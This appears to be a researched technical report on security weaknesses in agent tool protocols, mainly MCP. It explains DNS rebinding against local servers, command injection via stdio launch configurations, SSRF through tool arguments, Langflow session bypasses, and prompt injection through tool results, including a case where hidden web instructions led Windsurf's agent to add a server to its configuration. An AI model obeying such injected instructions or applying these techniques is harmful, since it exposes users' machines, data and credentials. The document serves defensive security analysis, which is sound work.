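# The attack surface of agent tool protocols: sessions, event streams and authorisation

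## How does an agent connect to a tool server?

An agent tool protocol is a set of rules for how an AI application calls programs and services that other people run. A language model on its own only produces text, so to read a calendar or query a database, the application around it has to send a request to another program and bring back the answer. The protocol fixes the form of that exchange so that any application can work with any service. Each connection adds to the application's attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can put data in or take data out.

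The dominant protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024. Before then, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pair of application and data source. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and in December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and Block co-founded. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July, developers download its main software development kits (SDKs, ready-made libraries for building clients and servers) nearly half a billion times a month, though this probably includes many downloads by automated builds. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the directory for Anthropic's assistant, Claude, lists over 950 tool servers, which millions of people use every day.

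### The parts and their messages

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the tool servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop. It runs a separate client for each tool server it connects to, and can run many clients at once, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). A tool server is a program that may run on the user's machine or in a company's data centre, and its developer may have no relationship with the host's developer.

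Take a user who asks an assistant what is in her calendar on Friday. When the host first connected to the calendar server, its client sent a request named `tools/list`, and the server returned its catalogue. Each entry in the catalogue consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the expected arguments, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation on tools. The host places these entries before the model, which decides from the wording alone whether a tool suits the request. The description is therefore text that the server's author writes and the model reads. In this case the model picks a tool called `list_events` and fills in the date, and the client sends the following message:

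```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_events",
            "arguments": {"date": "2026-10-09"}}}
```

The format is JSON-RPC, a simple convention for calling a function in another program by sending it structured text. The server repeats the request ID, here 7, in its response so that a client with several calls under way can match each response to its request. A message without an ID is a notification and gets no reply. The response to call 7 contains the tool result, which may include text, images or structured data. The client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the model's context, and the model either writes its answer or calls another tool. MCP governs only the exchange between client and server, not how the host uses the model or manages the material that servers return.

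### One call over three transports

The message above is the same however it travels. What has changed repeatedly since 2024 is the transport, the channel between client and server.

MCP began with a single desktop application connecting to a local process, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to the 2026 revision. The stdio transport, short for standard input and output, serves that setup. The client starts the calendar server as a process on the user's machine, writes the `list_events` request to the server's input as one line of text, and reads one line back from its output. A line break marks the end of a message, so no message may contain one. The server can write its logs to a separate error channel. When the user quits the application, the client closes the server's input and the process ends. The server needs no identifier for the client because only one client is connected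 to it.

A remote server cannot use a pipe, so it communicates over HTTP. Each HTTP request gets one response, and the server cannot send anything more until the client makes another request. Server-sent events (SSE) get around this limit by keeping the response open so that the server can send messages one after another. Slides from the MCP Dev Summit (2026) in Bengaluru show an event as a few lines of text, with the JSON-RPC message on a line marked as data and, optionally, an event ID that lets the client resume after a disconnection.

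The original remote transport, HTTP+SSE, is defined in the November 2024 Model Context Protocol transport text and uses two addresses. The client first sends an HTTP GET to one address, which opens the event stream. The server's first event contains the second address, and the client must send all its messages there by HTTP POST. The `list_events` request goes out by POST, and the answer with ID 7 comes back as an event on the open stream. Because one conversation is split across two HTTP exchanges, the server must match each incoming POST to the right open stream.

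The specification left that problem to implementers, requiring only that the server send the client an address. The official SDK solved it with a session ID, which the server uses to link separate requests to one client. Glama's *MCP SSE Transport*, a set of notes on one server built with the SDK, shows that the server records open streams by session ID. The address sent to the client contains this ID, so the server can match every POST to its stream. Operators found the design awkward once they ran several copies of a server behind a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests among them. The stream is held in the memory of one copy, so a different copy that receives the POST can't match it to the stream. The load balancer must therefore keep sending each client's requests to the same copy, a practice called sticky sessions.

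Streamable HTTP replaced this transport in March 2025. The server has a single address, and the client sends every message as a new POST to it. In the revisions up to November 2025, the exchange starts with a handshake. The client posts an `initialize` request with its protocol version and the features it supports, the server replies with its own, and the client confirms. The server may include a session ID in an HTTP header of its reply, and the client must then repeat that ID in every later request. The client can post the `list_events` call only after this handshake. The server chooses whether to answer with a single JSON object or with an event stream that carries interim messages and then the result.

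The client may also send a GET request to the same address to open a stream for messages that don't answer a particular request. A server may attach IDs to its events so that a client that loses its connection can reconnect, send the last event ID it received, and get the messages it missed. The Model Context Protocol transport specification limits replay to messages from the broken stream and treats the event ID as a cursor within that stream. If the session has expired, the server returns HTTP 404 and the client starts again with a new handshake.

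The revision of 28 July 2026 keeps the name Streamable HTTP but drops most of this machinery. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) shows how a search call that used to need a handshake and a session ID becomes one self-contained request. For the calendar, the client posts `list_events` without a handshake first. A metadata field in the request carries the protocol version, the client's name and its supported features. HTTP headers repeat the method and tool name so that gateways can route the request without reading the body. Servers must reject a request whose headers and body don't match.

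The server may still answer with an event stream, but the stream now serves only that request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* removes both the separate GET stream and resumption. If the connection breaks, the client loses the call and must send it again under a new ID. Closing the stream also counts as cancelling the request, whereas the earlier rules said servers should not treat a dropped connection as a cancellation.

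Other agent protocols have similar designs. Agent2Agent, which Google published in April 2025, commonly sends JSON-RPC over HTTP, streams updates through server-sent events and links messages with task and context identifiers. It differs mainly in connecting an agent to another agent rather than to a set of tools.

### What sessions and open streams were for

Sessions let the server keep state between calls. Some tools make sense only when called in sequence. For example, one call opens a web page in a remote browser, and the next clicks a button on it. The server has to link both calls to the same browser, and a session ID gave it a convenient way to do so. The session also preserved what the client and server had agreed in the handshake, and let the server offer different tools on different connections.

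Open streams let servers send progress updates while slow tools ran. During a four-minute report, for example, the user could see these updates instead of a frozen screen. Servers also used streams to tell clients that the list of available tools had changed.

The most demanding use was a request from server to client. For example, a server could request the user's confirmation before deleting calendar events, which MCP calls elicitation. It could also request text from the host's model (sampling) or a list of the folders the user had opened to it (roots). A server cannot start an exchange over HTTP, so it had to send these requests on a stream that was already open. The client replied in a separate POST, which the server had to match to the tool call that was still waiting.

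According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, running all this at scale required sticky routing, a session data store shared by all copies of the server, and gateways that inspect the body of each message. The maintainers gave this burden on operators as their reason for the 2026 change, whose effect on security is a separate matter.

The new revision provides another way to serve each of the old purposes. For continuity, a server can issue a state handle, which is an identifier that the model later passes back as an ordinary tool argument. In the announcement's example, a tool that creates a shopping basket returns a `basket_id`, and the model supplies that ID when it calls the tool that adds an item. This moves the state from a header that only software handled to a value that the model reads and passes on. The maintainers regard this as an improvement because the model can carry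 a handle from one tool to another, but they report this from experience and give no measurements.

The server still sends progress notices on the response stream of the call they relate to. To be notified of changes to the catalogue, a client can send a `subscriptions/listen` request, and the server keeps the response open. When a server needs something from the client during a call, it ends the call and the client repeats it with the answer. For example, if the calendar server needs a confirmation, it returns a result marked as requiring input, with its question attached. The client puts the question to the user, then sends the original call again with the answer and a block of state that the server supplied. Any copy of the server can handle the repeated call, because the message contains everything needed. A server may ask only while it is processing a request from the client, so any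 question that reaches the user should relate to such a request.

### One sign-in, step by step

A session ID links requests to each other but does not establish who the user is or what she has allowed. For that, MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets a program act for a user at a service without having her password. Authorisation is optional in MCP. The Model Context Protocol (2025) authorisation specification covers only HTTP connections. Under the specification, servers on the stdio transport should instead take their credentials from the environment in which they start.

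Suppose the calendar server is remote and requires a sign-in. The client posts its first request without a credential, and the server refuses it with HTTP status 401. The refusal includes the address of a metadata document and, ideally, the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as reading events without changing them. The metadata document names the authorisation server, which obtains the user's consent and issues access tokens. The calendar company may run this server itself or use an identity provider. The client then fetches a second document from the authorisation server to find the sign-in page and learn which safeguards the server supports.

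At this point the authorisation server has to identify the application making the request. In traditional OAuth, a developer registers the application in advance, and MCP permits this. But a host may connect to servers its developer has never heard of, so the specification provides two other routes. With dynamic client registration, the client submits its details and immediately receives a new identifier. With a client ID metadata document, the identifier is a web address where the developer has published a file containing the application's name and other details. The 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration in favour of metadata documents. The newer method requires the authorisation server to fetch an address supplied by an unknown party, which raises the risk of server-side request forgery (SSRF), where an attacker makes a program fetch an address that the attacker could not reach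 directly.

However the client registers, its registration includes one or more redirect URIs, which are the addresses where the authorisation server can send the user's browser after she makes her decision. For a desktop application, the redirect URI usually points to the user's own machine, where the application is listening. The authorisation server must compare the URI in each sign-in request with the registered ones and accept only an exact match.

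The host then opens the browser at the sign-in page. The link contains the client's identifier, the redirect URI, the requested scopes and a `resource` parameter with the address of the calendar server. The user signs in and sees a consent page, which typically names the application and the permissions it requests. If she agrees, the authorisation server sends her browser to the redirect URI with an authorisation code attached. The client must then exchange this code for a credential for the calendar in a direct request to the authorisation server.

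The authorisation code passes through the browser, so another program might intercept it. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes a stolen code useless on its own. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random secret and sends only a hash of it, from which nobody can feasibly work out the secret. To redeem the code, the client must present the secret itself, and the authorisation server checks that it matches the hash. MCP clients must use PKCE, and must abandon the sign-in if the authorisation server does not advertise support for it.

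The client exchanges the code for an access token and sends the `list_events` call again with the token in a header. It must include the token in every later request too, even within the same session. Before acting, the calendar server checks the token's audience, the field that names the service for which the token is valid. A token that the user granted for her email service should fail this check, and the calendar server must not accept it or pass it on to anyone else. The server also checks the token's scopes. If the model next tries to delete an event and the token permits only reading, the server returns status 403 and names the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user for further consent. When the checks succeed, the server can link the request to a principal, the authenticated user or client on whose behalf it is made.

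### Five revisions

The protocol originally had no general framework for authorisation. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1, along with Streamable HTTP (Model Context Protocol, 2025, March changelog). The June revision classed tool servers as resource servers, which check tokens and point clients to the separate service that issues them (Model Context Protocol, 2025, June changelog). In a post on den.dev, Den Delimarsky, who worked on the new text, counted this separation among its biggest changes. The June revision also required clients to name the intended server when they request a token, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another.

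Authorisation also changed in several ways in 2026, though less than the transport did. Under one change listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, clients must check which authorisation server a sign-in response came from, if the response states it, before they redeem the code. Clients must also store their credentials separately for each authorisation server and never present them to a different one.

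| Revision | Transport | Sessions | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | stdio and HTTP+SSE | No standard session header; the server links POSTs to a stream through the address it gives out | No general framework |
| 2025-03-26 | Streamable HTTP in place of HTTP+SSE | Optional session ID in an HTTP header | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 2025-06-18 | One JSON-RPC message per POST; header for the protocol version | As before | Tool servers become resource servers; clients must name the target server when requesting a token |
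| 2025-11-25 | Servers may close a stream early and let the client reconnect | As before | Client ID metadata documents; OpenID Connect discovery; consent to further scopes in steps |
| 2026-07-28 | One self-contained POST per request; no GET stream and no resumption | No handshake or session ID; state handles where a server needs continuity | Check on the issuer of a sign-in response; credentials tied to one authorisation server; dynamic registration deprecated |

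Clients and servers using several of the revisions in the table will run side by side for some time. The main SDKs, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the 2026 revision on the day of its release, but it breaks compatibility, and developers whose servers depend on session IDs have to rewrite part of their code. The maintainers have also promised to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, a period that now applies to HTTP+SSE, sampling and dynamic client registration. A host connecting to an older server still has to perform the handshake and carry the session ID.

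## Which entry points does the connection open, and how exposed are they?

A tool connection has several entry points because the host, client, tool server and model each act on input from another part. How much an entry point matters depends on who can reach it. Attackers can reach some from anywhere on the internet, but can reach others only if they have an account or a user opens a malicious web page.

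### Four attackers

An outsider on the network has no account and no relationship with the user, but can send HTTP requests to a remote calendar server just as a client does. A server on the user's own machine is harder to reach, but if she opens a web page that the outsider controls, the page can send requests to the server from her browser, which runs on the same machine.

A sign-in check does not protect a server's users from each other, because they all have valid accounts. That protection depends on whether the server keeps each user's data, sessions and unfinished requests separate. On a service with free registration, an outsider can get an account within minutes.

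A malicious server is one controlled by someone who means harm, either its operator or someone who has taken it over. It can send the client false descriptions, false results and misleading sign-in addresses. The user may have installed it in good faith, since a server can change after installation. Kraishan (2026, *Same Name, Different Server*) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found 370 whose remote address had moved to a different host while the name stayed the same. Many of these moves probably have an ordinary cause, such as a new hosting company, but the protocol does not notify installed clients of them.

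An attacker can exploit the connection without accessing it directly. They can put instructions in a calendar invitation sent to the user or on a public web page. When a tool fetches that content, the instructions reach the model in the tool result. If the model follows them, the attacker can influence the next tool call, which reaches the server with the user's valid credential.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | What a flaw there can yield |
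|---|---|---|
| Launch command (stdio) | Anyone who can change the host's configuration, including a content author whose text leads an agent to edit it; the publisher of a malicious server | Commands that run with the rights of the host |
| Local port | A web page open in the user's browser; other programs on the machine | Calls to local tools, and in the worst case commands on the machine |
| Session creation (revisions up to November 2025) | Outsiders, if the server requires no sign-in; otherwise any user | A valid session ID, and another user's session if the IDs are predictable |
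| Message endpoint | Outsiders, if the server requires no sign-in; otherwise any user | The tool catalogue and direct tool calls |
| Event stream | Anyone who obtains the identifier of someone else's stream; a malicious server | Another user's results, or false messages to the client |
| Login and registration endpoints | Outsiders; a malicious server that supplies false sign-in addresses | Authorisation codes and access tokens; requests from the client to internal addresses |
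| Tool arguments | Anyone who can call the tool; a content author who influences the model | Requests, database queries or commands that run with the server's rights |
| Tool descriptions | A malicious server; anyone who can alter its code | Influence over which tools the model calls, and with what data |
| Tool results | A malicious server; a content author | Text that the model may follow as an instruction |

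The launch command and the local port require no remote server. Researchers have found some of the most severe flaws in local setups, even though a user might expect a tool on her own machine to be the safest arrangement.

### How a web page reaches a server on localhost

A tool server for local use often listens on localhost, a computer's name for itself, usually at the IP address 127.0.0.1. Other machines cannot connect to that address, but the user's browser can, and it runs code from every page she opens.

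Browsers restrict that code through the same-origin policy, which generally prevents a script from one origin from reading responses from another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a page's address. A page can still make the browser send certain simple requests to a different origin, and the server there will act on them unless it has a check that rejects them. An attacker can therefore trigger an action without seeing the response, which is called cross-site request forgery.

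DNS rebinding also gets around the limit on reading, by exploiting the domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into IP addresses. The attacker registers a domain and runs its DNS server. When the user opens a page on that domain, the DNS server first returns the public address of the attacker's web server, which serves a page containing a script. The script waits until this DNS answer expires, then sends a second request to the same name. This time the DNS server returns 127.0.0.1, so the browser connects to the program listening on the user's own machine. The name and port have not changed, and the browser still treats the exchange as within the attacker's origin, as Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* explains. The script can therefore read the replies. If the local tool server requires no sign-in, the script can request the catalogue and call the tools in it.

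Two HTTP headers let the server detect the trick, because the browser writes them and a page's script cannot change them. The Host header contains the name the script asked for. After rebinding, that is still the attacker's domain, so a server that accepts only `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` will refuse the request. The Origin header names the site whose page made the request, and a server can compare it with a list of permitted sites.

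A server should check both the Host and Origin headers. Browsers omit the Origin header from some requests, including GET requests to the page's own origin, and a rebound request looks like one of these to the browser. The server can still detect the attack from the Host header. A page that addresses localhost directly, without rebinding, sends an acceptable Host value, but the Origin header, when the browser includes it, shows where the request came from. Neither header proves who is calling, because programs other than browsers can set both to any value.

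MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers, had none of these protections in its early versions. It consists of a web interface and a proxy, a local program that connects the interface to the server under test. Because that server may use stdio, the proxy could start programs, and it let requests specify which command to run. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, reported that the proxy required no authentication. Any web page that could reach the proxy could therefore run commands with the developer's rights.

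Lumelsky, a researcher at Oligo Security, described two routes to the proxy, DNS rebinding and the address 0.0.0.0. Some browsers let public websites reach local programs through that address, although they were supposed to block such access. In both cases the developer only had to visit a page while Inspector was running. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists the flaw as *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) and gives it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

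Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. The proxy now generates a secret token at startup, refuses requests without it, and checks the Host and Origin headers. The token is separate from the MCP session ID. It blocks both browser routes because the attacker's page does not know it. Lumelsky also found Inspector instances that were reachable from the internet. An attacker could send requests to these without a browser and forge the headers, but would still need the token.

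The libraries developers use to build their own servers had the same omission. The official TypeScript SDK included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default until version 1.24.0, according to *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, a December 2025 entry in NVD, the United States government's vulnerability database. NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail* describes the same default in the Python SDK before version 1.23.0. A server was vulnerable only if it used HTTP on localhost, required no authentication, and its developer had not turned the protection on. Servers using the stdio transport were safe from this attack. The harm was also usually smaller than with Inspector, because the web page could use only the tools the server offered, but a server that reads local files could still expose a great deal.

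Changing a default protects only servers whose developers update the library, and some developers hesitate to change defaults at all. MCP's documentation advises servers to validate the Origin header on every connection. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had no way to check the Host header until version 0.25.0, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-11624*. That version added a list of permitted hosts to the existing list of permitted origins. To avoid breaking existing installations, both lists accept everything until the operator fills them in, though the program prints a warning at startup.

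### The dispute over launch commands

The stdio transport has no port for a web page to reach, but it depends on a launch command that the host reads from a configuration. On a desktop, the user normally writes or approves that configuration, so she decides what runs on her machine. The risk arises when a product lets somebody else write the configuration.

In April 2026 the software security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that MCP's official SDKs make this mistake far too easy. Its investigation began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users set up their own stdio server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers found that any operating-system command entered there would run on the machine hosting the assistant. If the command did not start a working tool server,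 the user received an error message, but only after the command had run. The researchers traced the behaviour through a LangChain library to the official MCP SDK. They then looked for other products in which user input reached the same function, and checked whether they could run a command through each product's connection handling.

The researchers succeeded on six live commercial platforms. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered signed-in users only remote transports, but its servers accepted a stdio configuration when the researchers altered the request. LangFlow, an agent-building tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who requested one, which let a stranger submit a launch command without logging in. OX Security counted 915 LangFlow instances on the public internet.

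Flowise, another agent builder, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but the researchers bypassed these restrictions by using an allowed program's option to run other programs. In the code editor Windsurf, instructions hidden in web content led the editor's agent to add a server to the MCP configuration file, and the editor started that server without further action by the user. The researchers also submitted a test entry to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

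| Product | CVE number | How the command got in | Status in OX Security's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Web interface | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Configuration from a signed-in user | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Web interface, no sign-in | Reported |
| Fay Framework | CVE-2026-30618 | Web interface, no sign-in | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Web interface, signed-in user, open registration | Patched |
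| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Web interface, no sign-in | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Web interface, no sign-in | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Bypass of a list of permitted commands | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Instructions in content that the agent read | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Substitution of the transport type in transit | Patched |

The list has ten entries but nine different numbers because Bisheng and Jaaz share one, presumably by mistake. OX Security rates the Upsonic flaw as high and the other nine as critical.

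The company puts the exposure at over 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but its announcement doesn't include a derivation for the last figure. An application that uses the SDK is vulnerable only if an untrusted person can influence the launch command, so none of the three figures is a count of systems on which an attacker could run commands. The tests on individual products are much better evidence.

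Anthropic declined to change the protocol. In its reply, which OX Security shared with the press and ITPro quotes, Anthropic did not consider the behaviour a valid vulnerability because changing the configuration file requires the user's explicit permission. OX Security also says that Anthropic called the behaviour expected and left it to developers to check their input. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, sided with the researchers in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* and called the finding a shocking gap in the security of AI infrastructure.

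Anthropic is right that a function for starting a local server has to start a program, and that the SDK cannot determine whether a command came from the developer or from a stranger. OX Security's own sample code labels passing user input to this function as bad practice, so the company's claim that every developer who builds on the SDK inherits the exposure is too broad.

The argument that the user gave permission applies to only some of the cases. It suits a desktop application that shows the user a proposed change and waits for approval. On LangFlow and Letta, the attacker supplied the command, and the machine's operator had no chance to refuse it. Even on the desktop, according to OX Security, Windsurf did not show the user what would change in the file. The immediate fault in these cases lies with the products, but when so many separate teams make the same error, the design of the library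 they share probably contributes to it.

OX Security proposed several changes to the SDKs. One is a list of permitted commands, but its own successful attack on Flowise shows that such a list is weak if it restricts program names and not their arguments. In a stricter version, the developer would define complete commands in advance and users could only choose among them. Any product can already do this without a change to the SDK. OX Security also suggested a setting that developers would have to switch on before the SDK ran arbitrary commands. This would not stop any attack by itself, but it would make developers aware of the danger while they write the code, with little inconvenience to anyone.

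### When a tool argument is an address

Tool arguments are an entry point to both remote and local servers. The model fills them in, but whoever wrote the text it has just read may choose the values. If a server doesn't require sign-in, an outsider can also supply the arguments directly.

Arguments that contain all or part of a web address risk server-side request forgery (SSRF). For example, the server for a tool that summarises web pages receives an address, fetches the page and returns its text. If the server runs inside a company's network, it can also fetch internal pages that the caller cannot open. On a cloud machine, it may also reach the metadata service, an internal address where programs on the machine get credentials.

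In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin wrote that five organisations had fixed this type of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin also wrote that five United States federal government MCP servers still had unresolved findings.

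Google's case is the best documented, because the company published an advisory that credits him. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, was in the MCP Toolbox, and an attacker could exploit it without controlling the whole web address. The caller could supply only the path, the part of the address after the host name. But NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* explains that the Toolbox followed redirects without restriction and did not check the IP address they led to. An attacker could therefore supply the path of a page that redirects to an internal system, and the Toolbox would follow it there. The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0.

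Two related flaws in the same product show that such a request can carry credentials. In one, a crafted argument made the Toolbox call unintended paths on the permitted host using the Toolbox's own credentials, so a tool for looking up a single user's record could reach administrative data, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-11720*. In the other, the Toolbox could leak an access token that belonged, depending on the configuration, either to the user or to the service account under which the Toolbox ran, which usually has broader access, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026).

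The details about JPMorgan and Weaviate come from Mohiuddin's own account. JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address the caller gave. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address, so the adaptation must have introduced the flaw. Weaviate fixed its flaw by restricting one module to Google's own hosts.

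Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all produce it. The five cases fit that prediction, but they cannot show how common the flaw is without a count of the servers he examined and found free of it. SSRF is also much older than MCP and occurs wherever a program fetches addresses on request. Agents add many small servers built to fetch things, and a model that can be manipulated into choosing the address.

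To close the hole, a server has to look up the host name, confirm that the IP address is public, connect to that exact address, and repeat the check after every redirect. If it looks up the name again when it connects, the attacker's DNS server can return a different address, which is DNS rebinding aimed at the server instead of the browser. Google's fix includes a guard against this, along with lists of permitted and blocked addresses. These checks are easy to get wrong. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server, a small tool for fetching web pages. The flaw was in the two functions meant to validate addresses. It has a severity score of 9.2, although OffSeq knew of no attack that exploited it.

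Like addresses, values that end up in a database query can be dangerous arguments. If the server inserts one without checking it, the caller can change what the query does. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports such a flaw in the server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, even though the server had a dedicated security component to check each query before running it. Akamai attributes such errors to the freedom MCP leaves developers, since the protocol does not prescribe how a server should authenticate to the system behind it or what rights it should have there.

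### How many servers are open?

Researchers can't tell how common the problem is from individual flaws, so they have either searched the internet for live servers or read the code that developers publish. The two largest live studies of this question are *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026). Kraishan's registry study and *My Credentials, Please* (2026) use static analysis, which examines code without running it. Akamai's review also used a fixed list of servers.

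| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers, from 28,715 candidates | Search engines for internet-connected systems, then an MCP handshake | 3,233 servers (40.55%) required no authentication |
| Padilla | 640 live remote servers in July 2026, of which 414 underwent tests | Eleven sources of addresses, then automated probes of the tools | 68 vulnerabilities to report; in one round, 106 of 464 servers required no credential |
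| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers in the public registry, August 2026 | 31 text patterns, with 414 results checked by hand | Signs of unauthenticated network exposure in 9.57%, or about 6.8% after correction |
| *My Credentials, Please* | Code of 4,292 local open-source servers | Static analysis for misuse of file access | 2,818 servers flagged as potentially vulnerable |
| Akamai | About 300 official servers | Automated review with AI support | Vulnerabilities in three servers |

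Zhou and colleagues' figure of 40% is the best available estimate of the share of remote servers that require no authentication. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 servers and found that all but one were MCP servers. Of the servers that did require authentication, about half used OAuth and the rest used a fixed token or key. The share of servers that expose something valuable is probably much smaller than 40%, because most of the open servers in a random selection the team examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, from which anyone could retrieve over 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses.

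Padilla's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth, but many of these used API keys or fixed tokens. His method also pushes the figure up because it leaves out many of the best-protected servers. He tested only servers that completed a handshake without credentials, and set aside those that answered with an authentication error, as servers that follow the MCP authorisation specification normally do. By the same measure, about 70% of the servers in the larger study lacked OAuth.

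Padilla's work is valuable because he tested what the tools do. Of the 414 servers, 29 showed signs of SSRF and 38 of command injection, in which a tool argument ends up in a command or query that the server executes. Some of this evidence is indirect. In one case he inferred SSRF because a request for the cloud metadata address took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the address, but a reply from the metadata service would be stronger proof. At the time of writing, he had published 19 of his 68 advisories. He was withholding the rest to give maintainers time to respond, so other researchers could not yet check them.

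Padilla's repeated scans also show how quickly the population of servers changes. Of the 464 servers he confirmed on 21 July, 193 did not respond three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without security review. Free hosting that suspends idle programs, or operators who blocked his scanner, would also produce this pattern.

The code studies report widely different rates. *My Credentials, Please* flags about two thirds of the servers it analysed, while Kraishan reports at least one finding of any kind in 15.2%. He also cites an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 servers. The studies look for different flaws and set different thresholds for raising an alarm, so their results do not establish a single rate of vulnerable servers. Akamai's three cases out of 300 would suggest a rate of 1%, but only for flaws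 serious enough to publish in servers maintained by established organisations.

Kraishan, unusually, measured how often his scanner was right by checking a sample of its alarms by hand, and found that 56% were real. For unauthenticated exposure, 30 of 42 alarms were real, but for command injection only 7 of 42 were, because matching text patterns cannot show whether a dangerous-looking value ever reaches a command line. Multiplying each raw result by the share of real alarms in its class reduces the proportion of servers with a severe finding from 11.1% to about 7.6%. He did all the labelling himself, and a second person might have judged some cases differently. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, since servers with many stars on the code-hosting site GitHub had only slightly lower odds of a severe finding.

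Live scans and code studies miss different things. A scan cannot detect stdio servers or those inside private networks, and it reaches only some of the public ones. The search company Censys had counted over 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026. Scan results also do not show whether an operator left a server open on purpose, as the publisher of a public documentation search might. Source code does not show how an operator runs the server. A gateway in front of it may require a sign-in that is not in the source, and a server with sound code may run with its protections turned off.

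Both live studies also focus on outside attackers. Zhou and colleagues assume the tool server is honest. Padilla assumes an attacker with no account and excludes content that misleads the host's model. His tests can find a server that admits people without accounts, but they cannot show whether a server that admits only its own users isolates them from one another.

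## How can an attacker take over another user's session?

A server that admits only its own users must still stop them from using each other's sessions. In MCP revisions up to November 2025, much of this protection depends on the session ID, and it can fail in three ways. The server may issue a session to someone who has never signed in, generate IDs that an attacker can predict, or accept a valid ID from anyone who presents it. Each failure needs its own fix, so the server must require sign-in before issuing a session, generate long random IDs, and check that the signed-in user owns the session.

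### Sessions for strangers

Langflow, the agent builder that gave a session token to anyone who requested one, has an automatic login setting so that a developer working alone on her own machine doesn't have to type a password. When the setting is on, Langflow signs users in as superusers with full administrative rights, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Langflow cannot distinguish the developer from a stranger who reaches the same address over the network. Its developers warn in the code that the setting bypasses authentication and is only for development, but version 1.12.8, released in October 2026, still had it on by default.

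In July, IBM, which receives vulnerability reports for Langflow, disclosed one such vulnerability as CVE-2026-9103. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), an anonymous request to the automatic login address returned a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow's default settings also let any website read its replies, which removed the same-origin policy's protection, so a page that a developer opened could collect a token through their browser. IBM told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1.

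That fix was incomplete. On 28 October IBM published CVE-2026-93680, an authentication bypass with a severity score of 9.8 that affects every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that earlier fixes had shortened the token's lifetime, but an anonymous request still returned a superuser session. A shorter lifetime limits the use of a stolen token but does little to stop an attacker who can request a new one at any time. Version 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default, and IBM offers no workaround for operators who cannot upgrade.

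Metasploit, a public collection of tools for testing known flaws, already includes a module for CVE-2026-93680. The module connects to Langflow's MCP endpoint without credentials, starts a session and lists the available tools, but runs no code on the server. Its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with automatic login turned on, and gives a narrower range of vulnerable versions than IBM does. According to The Hacker News, IBM's bulletin doesn't make clear whether servers with automatic login turned off are also vulnerable, so operators who have turned it off should still upgrade.

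An attacker with a superuser session can also gain control of the server. The October bulletin includes a second critical flaw, CVE-2026-110186, which lets an attacker without an account run code through the MCP tool list. Trent says the attacker uses the superuser session to find the tools that create and run flows, Langflow's name for workflows. The attacker then adds a flow containing their own Python code, and the server executes it. IBM has published much less detail, so this sequence is partly Trent's interpretation.

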